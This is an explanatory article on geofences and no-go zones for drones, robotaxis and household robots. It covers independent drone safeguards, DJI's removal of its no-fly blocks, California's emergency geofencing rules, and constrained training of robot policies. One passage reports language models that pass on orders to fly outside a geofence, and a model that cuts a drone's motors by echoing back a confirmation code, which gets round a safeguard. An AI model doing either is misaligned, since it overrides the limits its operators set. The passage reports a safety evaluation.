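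At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can still turn the drone around. At the termination boundary, it bypasses the autopilot and triggers a separate mechanism that cuts the motors or opens a parachute. Dill and colleagues point out that a geofence inside the autopilot shares its processor, sensors and software, so when the autopilot fails, the fence fails too. Safeguard has its own processor, sensors and software, and it is much simpler than an autopilot, which makes it cheaper to check to aviation standards.

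Young and colleagues first flew a drone back and forth across a boundary with Safeguard disconnected from all other systems, and found no false alarms and no missed detections. They then sent a drone at 8 m/s towards a forbidden road junction. It turned back at the warning boundary three times, getting closer to the junction on the later attempts because it was flying more slowly and the buffer had shrunk. Finally, they made the autopilot ignore every command, including the warning, and Safeguard forced a landing before the drone reached the junction.

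Geuther and colleagues actually cut the power, using an explosive wire cutter on the motor cable. The first cut was unplanned. When the operator switched to automatic flight, the drone surged upwards, began an emergency descent without holding its position, and drifted downwind towards the fence at about 4.5 m/s. The safety pilot tried to regain control. Safeguard cut the motors, and the drone fell inside the boundary. This is better evidence for an independent system than a staged failure would be, though it is only one case.

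The second drone fell as planned, from about 30 m at 5 m/s with a light wind behind it, and travelled 15 m horizontally into a net. The team estimated that a 15-knot wind would carry it 21 m. For a planned competition, the team had placed a 50 by 50 m flight area about 27 m inside the fence at its closest point. If the margin were 27 m on all four sides, a drone could use less than a quarter of the fenced ground.

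Safeguard also cuts the power if either of its two satellite position sources fails or if they disagree too much. This fail-closed design means a faulty receiver can bring down a drone that is otherwise working. An operator might accept that risk over an empty field but not over a crowd.

The test programme covered 48 flights and four hours in the air. It included the two real cut-offs and eight trial triggers, in which Safeguard lit a lamp or cut a dummy wire. Even if all ten had worked, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of 26%. *MOC Light-UAS-2511-01 Comment Response Document*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, gives a benchmark for drones with a termination system in a low-risk class of operation. Their probability of leaving the buffer on the ground should be 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that figure with flight tests alone would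 take 300,000 hours without an exit. As with warehouse trucks, most of the evidence has to come from analysis of the components and software.

European rules apply the same layering to whole operations. *Operational Permit* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a campaign in Saxony in which drones flew more than 10,000 km photographing farmland. A drone that left its planned area entered a contingency volume and had to turn back. If it left that volume too, the operator had to end the flight, and the drone had to come down within a further buffer on the ground. The German guidelines assume that a drone banks at no more than 30°, but the team's drone could bank at 40°. By the standard formula for a level turn, that cuts the turning radius at 25 m/s from 110 m to 76 m, which supports the team's case for using its own figures. EN 4709-005, a European standard for testing keep-in fences,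 also has two stages, with a caution when the drone leaves the planned area and a warning when it leaves the larger volume (iTeh Standards, *Aerospace series*).

### Bad positions, old zones and lost maps

A geofence can fail without an attacker, and a wrong position is the most familiar cause. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), a paper on monitoring software for aircraft, shows a flight path that crosses its fence several times and suggests flawed position estimates as a possible reason. Reflected signals, too few satellites, or deliberately false satellite signals can cause such errors. A second receiver helps if the first breaks, but less if both pick up the same reflections. Young and colleagues therefore gave Safeguard another source of position for places with poor reception, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground.

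Even an independent geofence fails if its zone data is wrong. A drone that flies offline uses a copy of the zones saved before take-off. If an authority closes an area ten minutes later, the drone can estimate its position and run every test correctly, and still fly in. Zones around wildfires can appear this quickly. Dill and colleagues mention 15 drone intrusions that complicated aerial firefighting in the United States in 2014 and 2015, although they don't attribute them to old data. They want zone data to meet the standards for airliners' navigation databases, which cover timeliness, completeness and a record of every change. A designer could also give the data an expiry time and block take-off after it, but this would ground any drone that can't get an update. Updates can also remove protection, as when DJI withdrew its no-fly zones in the United States.

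Up-to-date data can still put the zone in the wrong place. British maps often use a different coordinate system from satellite receivers, and the same latitude and longitude can refer to points about 100 m apart in the two. Software that confuses them shifts the whole fence by four times the margin calculated above. Heights can be confused too. Xu (2018), in *EU H2020 GAUSS Project. Geo-Fencing Software System*, explains that satellite receivers measure height from an idealised model of the Earth, whereas building data gives height above the ground, so the same ceiling figure refers to a different altitude in each system.

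Indoors, losing the map is a greater danger than position error, because the zones set in the app disappear with it. A vacuum moving at 0.3 m/s with a standard error of 5 cm needs a margin of only about 26 cm, using the delay and braking from the earlier stopping table. A household could easily leave that much space around a fireplace, so accuracy doesn't explain why Eufy recommends magnetic strips there. Safeguard ends the flight when it loses its position, but a vacuum that loses its map may keep moving without its no-go zones.

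The strip still works in that situation because the magnet sensor works without a map. It is less independent than Safeguard, since the same processor and wheels have to respond, but it removes the most likely cause of failure. An owner can use both the strip and the line in the app, with the strip at least 15 cm in front of the hearth to allow for the distance the example vacuum overran, and the line farther out so that the robot usually turns before it reaches the magnet.

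## Does a robot have to obey a digital boundary?

Even a correctly placed geofence keeps a robot out only if somebody makes the robot obey it. A boundary on a digital map may be a request that the machine's owner is free to ignore, a block that the manufacturer builds in and can later remove, or an order backed by law. Most American drone pilots now get a warning that they can dismiss. Since July 2026, robotaxi companies in California have had to by law direct their cars away when an emergency official tells them to.

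*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) tested whether language models that command drones would decline an order to send a drone outside its geofence, and whether the server would block the order if they didn't. The models declined in 48 of 110 trials. In the other 62, they passed the order on, and the server refused it every time. With no failures in 62 attempts, the server's failure rate could still be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence, though a fixed software check should vary less from trial to trial than a model's judgement does.

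Some other commands needed only a confirmation code. Grok 4.20, with its reasoning turned off, cut the drone's motors in all ten trials by returning the code the server had just sent it. The drone was on the ground each time. This kind of confirmation is closer to a request than to a block, because whoever sends the command can also confirm it.

### Requests: the example of robots.txt

The best-studied digital request is robots.txt, a text file listing the pages a site owner wants web crawlers to leave alone. Crawlers are programs that download pages automatically, for instance to build a search index or collect AI training data. A site owner who writes a crawler's name and then "Disallow: /drafts/" is asking that crawler to skip all pages whose addresses on the site start with "/drafts/". The crawler downloads the file and does the checking itself, so nothing in the file stops it from fetching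 a forbidden page.

RFC 9309 (2022), the internet standard for robots.txt files, states that the rules are not a form of access authorization. It also warns that listing a private page in the file reveals where the page is. A crawler may fetch everything if the file doesn't exist, but it must assume that the whole site is off limits if a server error keeps it from getting the file.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and used server logs to track how 130 self-identified bots responded over 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules. Some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt.

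TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, found in its *State of the Bots* reports that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt on its customers' sites rose from about 3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits when publishers worry about crawlers. Its figures also count requests rather than bots, so a few aggressive crawlers could explain much of the rise.

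Some companies also argue that the rules don't cover everything their software does. Perplexity, an AI search company, says in its documentation that its program for fetching pages at a user's request generally ignores robots.txt, because a person asked for the page. The owner of a delivery robot could make the same argument about a delivery that a person requested.

These compliance rates are weak evidence of how often physical robots would obey a published boundary. Anyone can quickly write a crawler and give it a false name, whereas a robotaxi has a number plate, an owner and usually a permit that the owner can lose. But a website can enforce its rules by withholding the page, while a published boundary around a garden can't physically stop a drone. The finding about strict rules probably applies to robots too, since an owner has more reason to ignore a boundary the more it restricts the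 robot.

### Published boundaries for drones and cars

NoFlyZone.org, launched in 2015, worked much like a robots.txt file for gardens. American householders could register their address, and participating drone makers would program their drones to avoid it. The scheme had no effect on drones from other makers, and the margin a geofence needs would have closed neighbouring gardens to drones too.

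European Union rules require member states to publish their restricted drone zones in a common digital format. Drones in several of the EU's product classes, including C1 to C3, must have a "geo-awareness" function that loads this data and warns the pilot of a possible breach. The pilot has a legal duty to stay out, but the rules don't require the drone to stop. The lightest class, for drones under 250 grams, doesn't need the function.

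Road closures work in a similar way. Many American road agencies publish theirs in a format called the Work Zone Data Exchange, which gives the stretch of road, the start and end times and the lanes affected. A robotaxi company can load this data into its maps and route cars around the closure. However, the duty to stay out comes from the closure itself, not from the feed. If a crew starts two hours early and nobody updates the feed, the car still has to recognise the cones.

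### DJI's no-fly zones

No law required DJI, a Chinese company with about 70% of the world drone market, to block its drones from restricted areas, and it has stopped doing so for US users. The company introduced geofencing in 2013, starting with airports. It added zones in 2015 and 2016, after a drone crashed on the White House lawn, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users* (2025). A November 2015 update added live data on temporary restrictions (Leswing, 2015).

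Wildfires were a difficult case because official flight restrictions often came too late. The US Interior Department explained in *As Wildfire Season Continues to Heat up, Interior Partners with Industry* that crews control 98% of wildfires within 24 hours, before fire managers request a flight restriction. A drone that relied on official restrictions would therefore have had no zone to avoid at most fires. To fill that gap, the department shared its own fire data with DJI and other companies.

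A DJI drone would not take off inside a no-fly zone, and in flight it would stop at the zone's edge. Pilots with a good reason to enter could apply to DJI for an unlocking licence. Other pilots found ways to disable the restriction.

DJI began replacing its block on flights into no-fly zones with warnings in January 2024, in the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France (DJI, 2025). The United States followed on 13 January 2025, and the remaining EU countries were due to follow that month. The app now shows the old no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones", and the pilot can dismiss the alert and fly on. In November 2025, DJI began extending the change to the rest of the world, with agricultural drones to follow from December (DJI, 2025).

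The company gave several reasons, including that the pilot is legally responsible for the flight and that regulators had more than ten years to require geofencing but chose not to. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed in NBC 7 San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires* that it does not require geofencing. Regulators have instead preferred tools such as Remote ID, a broadcast signal that identifies a drone much as a number plate identifies a car.

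Another reason is delay. DJI pointed out that a pilot with instant FAA approval to fly near an airport could still have to wait for DJI staff to review an unlocking request. The wait could hold up rescue teams as well as businesses. DJI's zones also followed an international airport template that didn't always match the FAA's maps, so pilots could see two different boundaries for the same airport.

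The complaint about delay is the strongest of these, but DJI could have addressed it without removing the block for everyone, by automatically unlocking a zone for any pilot with FAA approval. DJI's claim that the system was always "educational" is weaker, because the system could stop a drone from taking off, and DJI's own announcement described its purpose as preventing pilots from entering restricted airspace by accident.

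Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety, and worried most about pilots who don't know the restrictions. Adam Welsh, DJI's current policy chief, told NBC 7 San Diego in response to similar criticism that people with bad intentions would have disabled the geofence anyway. This doesn't address Schulman's concern about pilots who mean no harm, though it may be true. *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026), an article for the US Forest Service, describes the pilots who fly near wildfires as often "criminal, careless or clueless". Blocking flights does the most good against the careless and clueless pilots.

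Critics also doubt that Remote ID can fill the gap. It helps police find a pilot but doesn't stop the drone, and Engadget noted that pilots can switch it off on DJI models under 250 grams. AVweb's *Firmware Update Removes Geofencing From DJI Drones* noted how hard it is to enforce flight restrictions during an emergency. Enforcement can work where the authorities invest in it. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, a team from the FBI and the sheriff's department used detection equipment to trace drones to their pilots and made 49 detections and intercepts in one day.

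Moore pointed out in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that DJI announced the change ten days after the US Commerce Department took a step towards banning its drones. The timing made some people suspect a political motive. DJI denied any connection, and it had already made the change in Europe, which supports the denial.

### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, Peter Akemann launched a drone in Santa Monica to look at the damage from the Palisades Fire. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), he flew it at least 2.5 km towards the fire and lost sight of it. It hit a Super Scooper, a plane that scoops up water to drop on fires, and left a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the wing. The plane landed safely, but aerial firefighting stopped for 30 minutes and the plane was out of service for four days.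 Repairs cost at least $65,169. Akemann agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour.

The drone was a DJI model, but the crash happened four days before the company removed the block in the US. The crash therefore can't show what the removal did, although news coverage often linked the two. It also doesn't show how an autonomous machine would treat a boundary, because a person was flying the drone.

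The crash may show a weakness in the old block, but even that is uncertain. The FAA had restricted drone flights near the fires, and the Forest Service says the drone violated a restriction. But Moore found that the plane's path appeared to stay outside the restricted areas. If so, a geofence might have made no difference. He dates the crash to 8 January, a day early, so he may have checked the wrong flights.

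The block did not keep drones out of the airspace over the Palisades and Eaton fires. NBC 7 San Diego reported 168 drone incursions there within a few days, all before the change. Some of those drones may have come from other makers, and some pilots may have disabled the block or flown without current data.

### Did incursions rise afterwards?

In an article quoted by Commercial UAV News, the director of public safety at DroneShield, which sells counter-drone equipment, wrote that there would "most certainly" be more incidents. DJI said there was no evidence that the European change had increased risk, but gave no figures.

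Several public counts cover the periods before and after the change. Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026) and The Debrief's *We are Going to Have a Catastrophic Event* (2025) give FAA figures for sightings near US airports. The change came a year earlier in the UK, where PoliticsHome obtained airport figures from the government for *Unauthorised Drone Flights Into UK Airports Double In Two Years* (2025), and DroneXL (2026) reported how many air ambulance flights drones had disrupted.

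| Count | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings near US airports, January to March | 327 (2024) | 411 (2025), 320 (2026) |
| Sightings near US airports, October to December | 382 (2019) | 304 (2025) |
| Incursions at UK airports | 43 (2023) | 70 (2024), 83 (to 9 October 2025) |
| Disrupted UK air ambulance flights | 8 (2023) | 6 (2024), 9 (2025) |

Drone sightings rise in warm weather, so counts should be compared with the same months of other years. In the US, sightings in the first quarter after the block was removed were 26% higher than a year earlier. A year later, with the block still gone, they had fallen slightly below their 2024 level, so the removal may not have caused the rise. A wave of "mystery drone" reports over New Jersey in late 2024 may explain it, because the reports led people to look up and report what they saw.

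Sightings are also a poor measure of zone entries. After a United Airlines crew reported a drone near Newark in June 2026, the FAA found no evidence of an unauthorized drone there. Mistaken reports could hide a modest increase in entries, though a large and lasting one would probably still be visible.

The UK airport figures fit the critics' prediction better. Incursions rose by 63% in the first year without the block, and kept rising. An expert told PoliticsHome that cheaper and more widely available drones had probably driven the increase, and it isn't possible to tell from the figures whether DJI's decision also contributed. The air ambulance numbers are too small to show a trend.

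Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, used antennas to detect drones over European cities, so it could compare incidents with the number of flights. It counted 1,743 encounters between drones and crewed aircraft in 2023 and 3,833 in 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Recorded encounters between drones, piloted aircraft in European cities “doubled in 2024”*. But Eurocontrol had also installed more antennas, especially in busy areas, and the share of drone flights with an encounter stayed fairly stable. The stable share is some evidence against a large effect, but it is indirect, because an "encounter" means coming within one nautical mile of an aircraft, which a drone can do without entering a forbidden zone.

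The wildfire counts are the most worrying and the hardest to interpret. The Forest Service recorded 218 drone sightings over fires in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined. However, 184 of the 218 came from the Los Angeles fires, mostly before the change. The other 34 are still nearly twice the earlier average of 18 a year. The Interior Department (2026) counted only 53 incursions in all of 2025, so the agencies are clearly counting different things.

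The National Interagency Fire Center's own count averaged 23 drone incursions a year, with a record of 41 in 2016, according to SAN's *Drones forced firefighting aircraft to stop efforts 10 times in 2024* (2024). By late August 2026, the center had already counted 73 for the year, according to My Radio Place's *113 New Fires Reported in the Country Wednesday*. Most were in Washington state, although DJI removed the block nationwide, which suggests that local fires or local reporting contributed heavily to the total.

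A drone also hit a police helicopter at a brush fire in Los Angeles in July 2026, according to FireRescue1's *Drone strikes LAPD helicopter during Calif. brush fire* (2026). Unlike the Super Scooper crash, this collision happened after the change, but one collision isn't enough to establish a trend. A geofence could have prevented it only if the drone was a DJI model, its software included the zone, and the pilot hadn't disabled the block.

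According to Flying, researchers at three American universities list the removal of geofencing among the factors that increase the risk of midair collisions. That is a reasonable judgement, but none of these counts measures how much risk the removal added. A convincing study would compare DJI drones with other makes, inside and outside the old no-fly zones, before and after the change. It would also have to account for the change taking effect gradually, because each American pilot kept the old zones until they went online and accepted the update.

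### California's emergency orders

California has gone further than a warning or a voluntary block. A 2024 law, AB 1777, and regulations announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (April 2026) let a local emergency official send an "emergency geofencing message" to companies that run driverless cars. The message identifies an area to avoid, such as the streets around a fire. The official sets how long the restriction lasts and can extend it.

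The message goes to the company rather than to the cars. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave the area or stay out. This is practical partly because there are so few companies: only six had received permits to test without a driver by June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). An official clearing drones from the same streets would have to reach every pilot nearby.

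The company has up to two minutes to send the instruction, and a robotaxi driving at 25 miles per hour covers 1.3 km in that time. The car then needs more time to find a way out. The message therefore can't replace a cone or a police officer at the edge of the area.

The exact duty is also narrower than the announcement's statement that cars inside the zone must leave and no others may enter. The definition now requires a manufacturer to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area, so a company could arguably comply on time while one of its cars stayed stuck in the zone. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department changed its draft after commenters objected that it went beyond the law.

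A blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, before the duty took effect, showed how easily that could happen. Waymo's robotaxis stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call included 53 minutes on hold. A digital message would have avoided the phone queue, but it could not have moved a car that was unable to continue by itself. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000, though it is unclear how many cars are on the road at once.

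Companies that break the rules risk losing their permits. Under the 2018 regulations, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, a penalty so severe that a regulator might hesitate to impose it over one car on the wrong street. The DMV can now also reduce the size of a fleet, restrict where and when it operates, or require a person in the car. The threat is credible because Cruise lost its driverless permits, although not for breaking an emergency geofence.

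The announcement and the committee's analysis were both written before the duty began in July, so they describe what companies must do, not how well they have complied. The regulations do not set a fine for each car that enters a zone. SB 1246, which the committee was considering in June 2026, would have added $10,000 penalties for a car that blocks the road and interferes with emergency operations. The committee's staff thought some of the bill's deadlines were unrealistic in city traffic but shared the concern about stranded cars at emergencies.

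## How is a no-go rule trained into a robot's policy?

Robots use markers and geofences to locate a zone while they work. Developers can instead train the rule into the policy beforehand by penalizing entries, having the policy imitate people who stay out, or teaching it to follow a ban stated in words. One of the best-documented methods, SafeVLA, cut safety violations in simulation by 84% without making the robot worse at its tasks. Like most research in this field, however, the study measured collisions and similar accidents rather than entries into a forbidden zone.

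### A price on every entry

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error, usually in simulation. Software scores each run with a reward, such as 10 points for delivering a parcel minus a little for every second it takes, and adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The simplest way to add a no-go rule is to subtract a penalty:

score = task reward − price × number of entries

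Suppose a shortcut through a forbidden study saves time worth 5 points. If the penalty for entering is 4 points, the policy still gains 1 point by taking the shortcut, so it learns to enter. Raising the penalty to 6 points makes entering a net loss of 1 point, so the policy learns to go around.

Even a penalty of 6 points for entering the study won't always keep the robot out. In a larger house, where the detour is longer and the shortcut is worth 8 points, the policy would enter. The developer could raise the penalty to 1,000, but then a small risk of accidental entry can outweigh the value of a trip. If driving past the open door carries a 1% chance of drifting over the threshold, each pass loses 10 points on average. A trip worth 5 points would then lower the score, so the highest-scoring policy leaves the robot in its dock.

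The developer also has to decide whether to penalize the robot once per entry or for every second it spends in the forbidden room. A robot that is already inside can't reduce a per-entry penalty by leaving, and a per-second penalty is small if the robot crosses the room quickly.

### A budget instead of a price

In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer sets a limit on violations and an algorithm finds the price. The problem is to

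maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ *d*

where the cost is the number of entries in a run, E is the average over runs, and *d* is the budget. A common way to solve it is to train the policy on a single score,

E[reward] − *λ* (E[cost] − *d*)

in which *λ*, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of a violation. After each batch of runs, the algorithm updates the price:

new *λ* = *λ* + *α* × (average cost − *d*), but never less than 0

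The step size *α* sets how fast the penalty per entry changes. Suppose the same study has a budget of 0.01 entries per run, a starting penalty of 4 and an *α* of 0.5. The policy enters on every run, so each update raises the penalty by 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.495. After three updates the penalty is 5.485 and the policy goes around. The average number of entries is now zero, so each update lowers the penalty by 0.005. After about 97 more updates it is back at 5 and the policy is about to start entering again. Real policies change more gradually, but *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) also lists oscillation among the method's known weaknesses.

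In the long run, the policy in this example enters the forbidden zone in one batch out of a hundred, which is what the budget allows. A budget of 0.01 entries per run permits 100 entries in 10,000 runs, and all 100 could happen in one home with an unusual doorway. Setting the budget to zero doesn't solve the problem. The average number of entries can't be negative, so the penalty could then rise but never fall, and a policy that occasionally strays by accident would end up as overcautious as one trained with a penalty of 1,000. No number of test runs without an entry could confirm that the entry rate was zero.

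Earlier work focused on meeting the constraint during training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) allows only a small change to the policy at each update, which bounds how badly an update could break the constraint. The bound applies to the average across runs, so the robot could still enter a forbidden zone on a particular run.

### SafeVLA's results

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a budget to a vision-language-action model controlling a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. The robot had to find an object in a house, pick up an object in front of it, or do both in sequence. The team drew on 150,000 computer-generated houses and tested the policy on each task in about 170 to 200 houses not used in training.

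The policy incurred a cost of 1 each time it broke one of five rules, none of which put an area off limits. The rules prohibited getting stuck or colliding in tight corners, hitting things it had seen earlier but could no longer see, disturbing fragile objects near its target, knocking down precariously placed items, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove.

SafeVLA started from SPOC, a policy trained by imitation. The main comparison was with FLaRe, which trains the same starting policy further by reinforcement learning for task success alone. A second version of FLaRe also penalized each violation by a fixed amount. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per run.

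| | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| FLaRe, task reward only | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe with fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA had 83.58% fewer total violations than FLaRe. Its success rate was higher on every task, by 3 percentage points on average (the 3.85% in the paper is a relative increase). The fixed penalty did much worse. It slightly increased violations in the pick-up task, and in the combined task it reduced violations but also lowered the success rate. Zhang and colleagues also tried several other fixed penalties, and every one that kept violations within the limit had a lower success rate than the adjustable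 penalty.

The size of the improvement partly reflects the limit the team set, which was 20% of FLaRe's violations, or about 2.3 per run for finding objects. Training brought violations below that limit within about the first million of its 15 million steps and kept them there. The averages also don't seem to obscure a few disastrous runs, since no SafeVLA run in the team's plotted distribution had more than 10 violations.

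The results for each rule are less encouraging for no-go zones. Collisions in corners and with objects out of view account for about 97% of the drop in violations. The rule most like a no-go rule is the ban on touching dangerous equipment, which SafeVLA broke an average of 0.065 times per run, against 0.020 for FLaRe, although the paper describes improvement in every category. Over 200 runs that would be 13 violations against 4, few enough that chance could explain the difference. The training method may also have contributed, because it set a single limit on the combined violations of all five rules. A policy can stay within such a limit by avoiding common collisions while rare, serious violations increase. A developer who needs a robot to stay out of one room should therefore set a separate limit for that room.

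Zhang and colleagues then changed the colours, lighting and materials in the test houses. The cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2. This exceeded the training budget in all four altered versions but was still far below FLaRe's cost in unaltered scenes. Success fell by about 4 percentage points on average. For the combined task, new colours raised the cost to 15.3, from 8.1 or 9.0 (the paper gives both figures for the unaltered scenes). The policy therefore remained mostly cautious, but meeting the budget in training didn't ensure that it would meet it in houses that looked different.

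On tasks the robot could not complete, SafeVLA's average safety cost was 2.2 and FLaRe's was 71.7, largely because FLaRe kept colliding with things. This matters for a no-go rule because a lost robot may be the most likely to enter a forbidden room.

The policy needed to practice around hazards to learn this. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in single rooms without the planted hazards, its safety cost for finding objects was 5.0 instead of 1.9. This is a good reason to train in simulation, where breaking a vase does no harm. The team also ran a trained policy on a real two-armed robot, but published videos of the trials rather than a count of violations.

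### Two methods from 2026

Averages also ignore where the robot is when it could still avoid a violation. Tayal and Nambi trained a second network to estimate, for each situation, whether the robot can still stay safe. Leaving out a discount for later events, the value it estimates is

*V* = the largest value, over all policies, of the smallest safety margin along the way

For a forbidden zone, the margin could be the distance to the boundary, counted as negative inside. The robot in the earlier stopping table needs 0.7 m to stop from 1 m/s. If it is heading straight for the zone at that speed from 0.3 m away, braking would leave it 0.4 m inside. If braking is the best it can do, *V* is −0.4. ShieldVLA trains the policy only for task reward where the estimate of *V* is safely positive, and only for safety elsewhere.

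In five simulated settings, ShieldVLA's cost was between 21% and 74% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher on average. Tayal and Nambi counted a run as successful only if it had no violations, which helps explain why they found that SafeVLA succeeded at finding its target 59% of the time, while its developers had reported 86.5%. On the same task, ShieldVLA succeeded 68% of the time with an average cost of 1.44, so it too falls far short of enforcing a prohibition.

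Much of the gain was in task success. On a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the full method had a cost of 6.9 and a success rate of 54%, compared with 7.8 and 33% when the same safety estimate was used as an ordinary penalty. The type of cost signal affected safety more. ShieldVLA normally uses graded scores from a vision-language model, which rates each camera image for things like closeness to obstacles. When a plain "collided" or "didn't collide" signal replaced these scores, the TurtleBot's cost fell to 2.8 and its success rate fell to 31%. Zone entry is also a yes-or-no event, so a developer who uses it directly as the cost signal may get a similarly cautious robot. A simulator can supply the distance to the boundary, which would give a graded signal.

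*SafeDojo* (2026) reduces the need for risky practice by training a robot arm's policy inside a video model that predicts what the cameras would show after each movement. With obstacles near the target, the policy finished 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA's training method. With obstacles further away, which neither policy had trained on, the rates were nearly equal at 49.62% and 49.50%. The video model and the collision detector still had to learn from 750 simulated runs with collisions for each group of tasks.

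Adjusting the penalty weight also appeared to help less in this study. On one task, keeping the weight fixed reduced the share of collision-free successes only from 48% to 46%. The starting weight mattered more, with 0.2 giving 58% and 0.6 giving 26%, even though the algorithm could adjust the weight in both cases. The predicted penalty ended up well within its limit, but *SafeDojo* states that this doesn't establish that the constraint would hold in deployment.

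### Copying people who keep out

Imitation needs no reward or price. People steer the robot through its tasks without entering the zone, and training makes their actions more likely. Poria, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise

E[log *π*(action | camera image, instruction, context)]

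over the recorded examples, where *π* is the probability that the policy assigns to the person's action.

This formula has no term for forbidden zones. If every recording shows the robot driving down the hall past the study, the policy learns to drive down the hall, which keeps the robot out of the study as long as its errands resemble the recorded ones. But if somebody asks for a book from the study, the policy has no recorded refusal to copy. If a wheel slips and the robot ends up inside, the recordings contain no example of backing out, because no demonstrator made that mistake. A developer can fill both gaps by deliberately recording refusals and recoveries.

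*SafeDojo*'s comparisons show that a model trained only on collision-free demonstrations can still collide with things. One such model completed 52% of its tasks, but only 39% without a collision, so a quarter of its successes involved one.

Developers can also train a policy on comparisons between a better and a worse way of doing the same task. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SafeVLA-Bench* with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, using safety labels for faults such as pressing too hard on something or moving an object that wasn't part of the task. The share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, which cut unsafe runs by over a third, though about one run in eleven still broke a rule.

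### Working out the rule from behaviour

People often avoid places without writing down a rule. A developer can use constraint inference to look for the rule that best explains their routes, then use that rule as the cost function in constrained training.

The method starts from a model of what people would do if nothing were forbidden. Let *q* be the chance that someone would cross the study on one trip if there were no rule. If the people in the recordings avoid it on *n* independent trips, a strict ban explains their behaviour better than no ban by a factor of

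1 / (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 90% of people would cut through the study when allowed, three trips around it favour a ban by a factor of 1,000. If only 5% would, ten trips around it give a factor of 1.7, which is almost no evidence, and reaching 1,000 would take about 135 trips. The method can therefore find a closed shortcut quickly, but it will probably miss a forbidden room at the end of a corridor if nobody had a reason to go there.

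A large factor doesn't establish why people stayed out, either. They may have been avoiding a wet floor or a sleeping baby, and a robot trained on that week's recordings would keep avoiding the room long afterwards. The model can also miss a real ban, because a single accidental entry rules out a strict ban unless the model allows for errors.

Inference has an advantage over plain imitation because it makes the rule a separate object. If the software stores the rule as a list of map cells, the owner can check it and delete the baby's room from it before training starts, which isn't possible if the rule is stored as another neural network.

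### Telling the robot in words

A vision-language-action model already takes written instructions, so the easiest approach would be to tell it "don't go into the study". The owner could change this rule in seconds, but current models may not follow it.

In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) gave the openly available model OpenVLA instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". In 95 of 120 simulated runs (79%), the robot did what the instruction ruled out. In the other 25 it completed no task, which also happened in about a fifth of runs with ordinary instructions. The wording seemed to matter somewhat. The robot carried out the forbidden task in 90% of runs with "do not" and 60% with "don't", though each phrase was tested in only 20 to 30 runs.

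A simple detector reading an early layer of the network could tell "not" from a filler word every time, so the word does reach the model. But a probe, a small model trained to read the robot's intended task from the network's internal activity, gave similar results for "X" and "not X". A likely reason is that this copy of OpenVLA had been fine-tuned on ten instructions, none containing a negation, so in training, the mention of a task had always meant "do it".

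*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added small layers to the robot policy π0.5 that turn a ban into a permitted alternative. For "place any food except the chips on the plate", the layers learn to make the model's internal activity resemble what "place the hamburger on the plate" would produce. This training used no new demonstrations and raised the success rate on instructions with exclusions from 2.6% to 88.5% in simulation and from 12.4% to 88.8% on real robots.

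These gains are large, but neither study tested forbidden zones, and the method fits objects better than areas. A robot told to pick up "any food except the chips" can pick up a hamburger instead, but one told to "fetch my glasses, but don't go through the study" still has to fetch the glasses and can only change its route. The method also trains on a chosen set of exclusions, so it may not work as well when an owner invents a new kind of rule.

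A written rule can also be posted where the robot drives, but a model that can read the sign still has to learn that the sign limits its route. *Rule-VLN* (2026) added traffic and other regulatory signs to a navigation benchmark, and the existing models it tested often broke more than 30–40% of the rules, including by driving into "No Entry" zones.

### What a trained rule offers, and what it lacks

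A trained rule needs no installation, and no one can disable it by kicking a boundary strip aside or losing a map. It can also cover hazards that nobody has marked. For example, a policy that has learned to keep away from stoves could help a household that would never put a beacon beside one.

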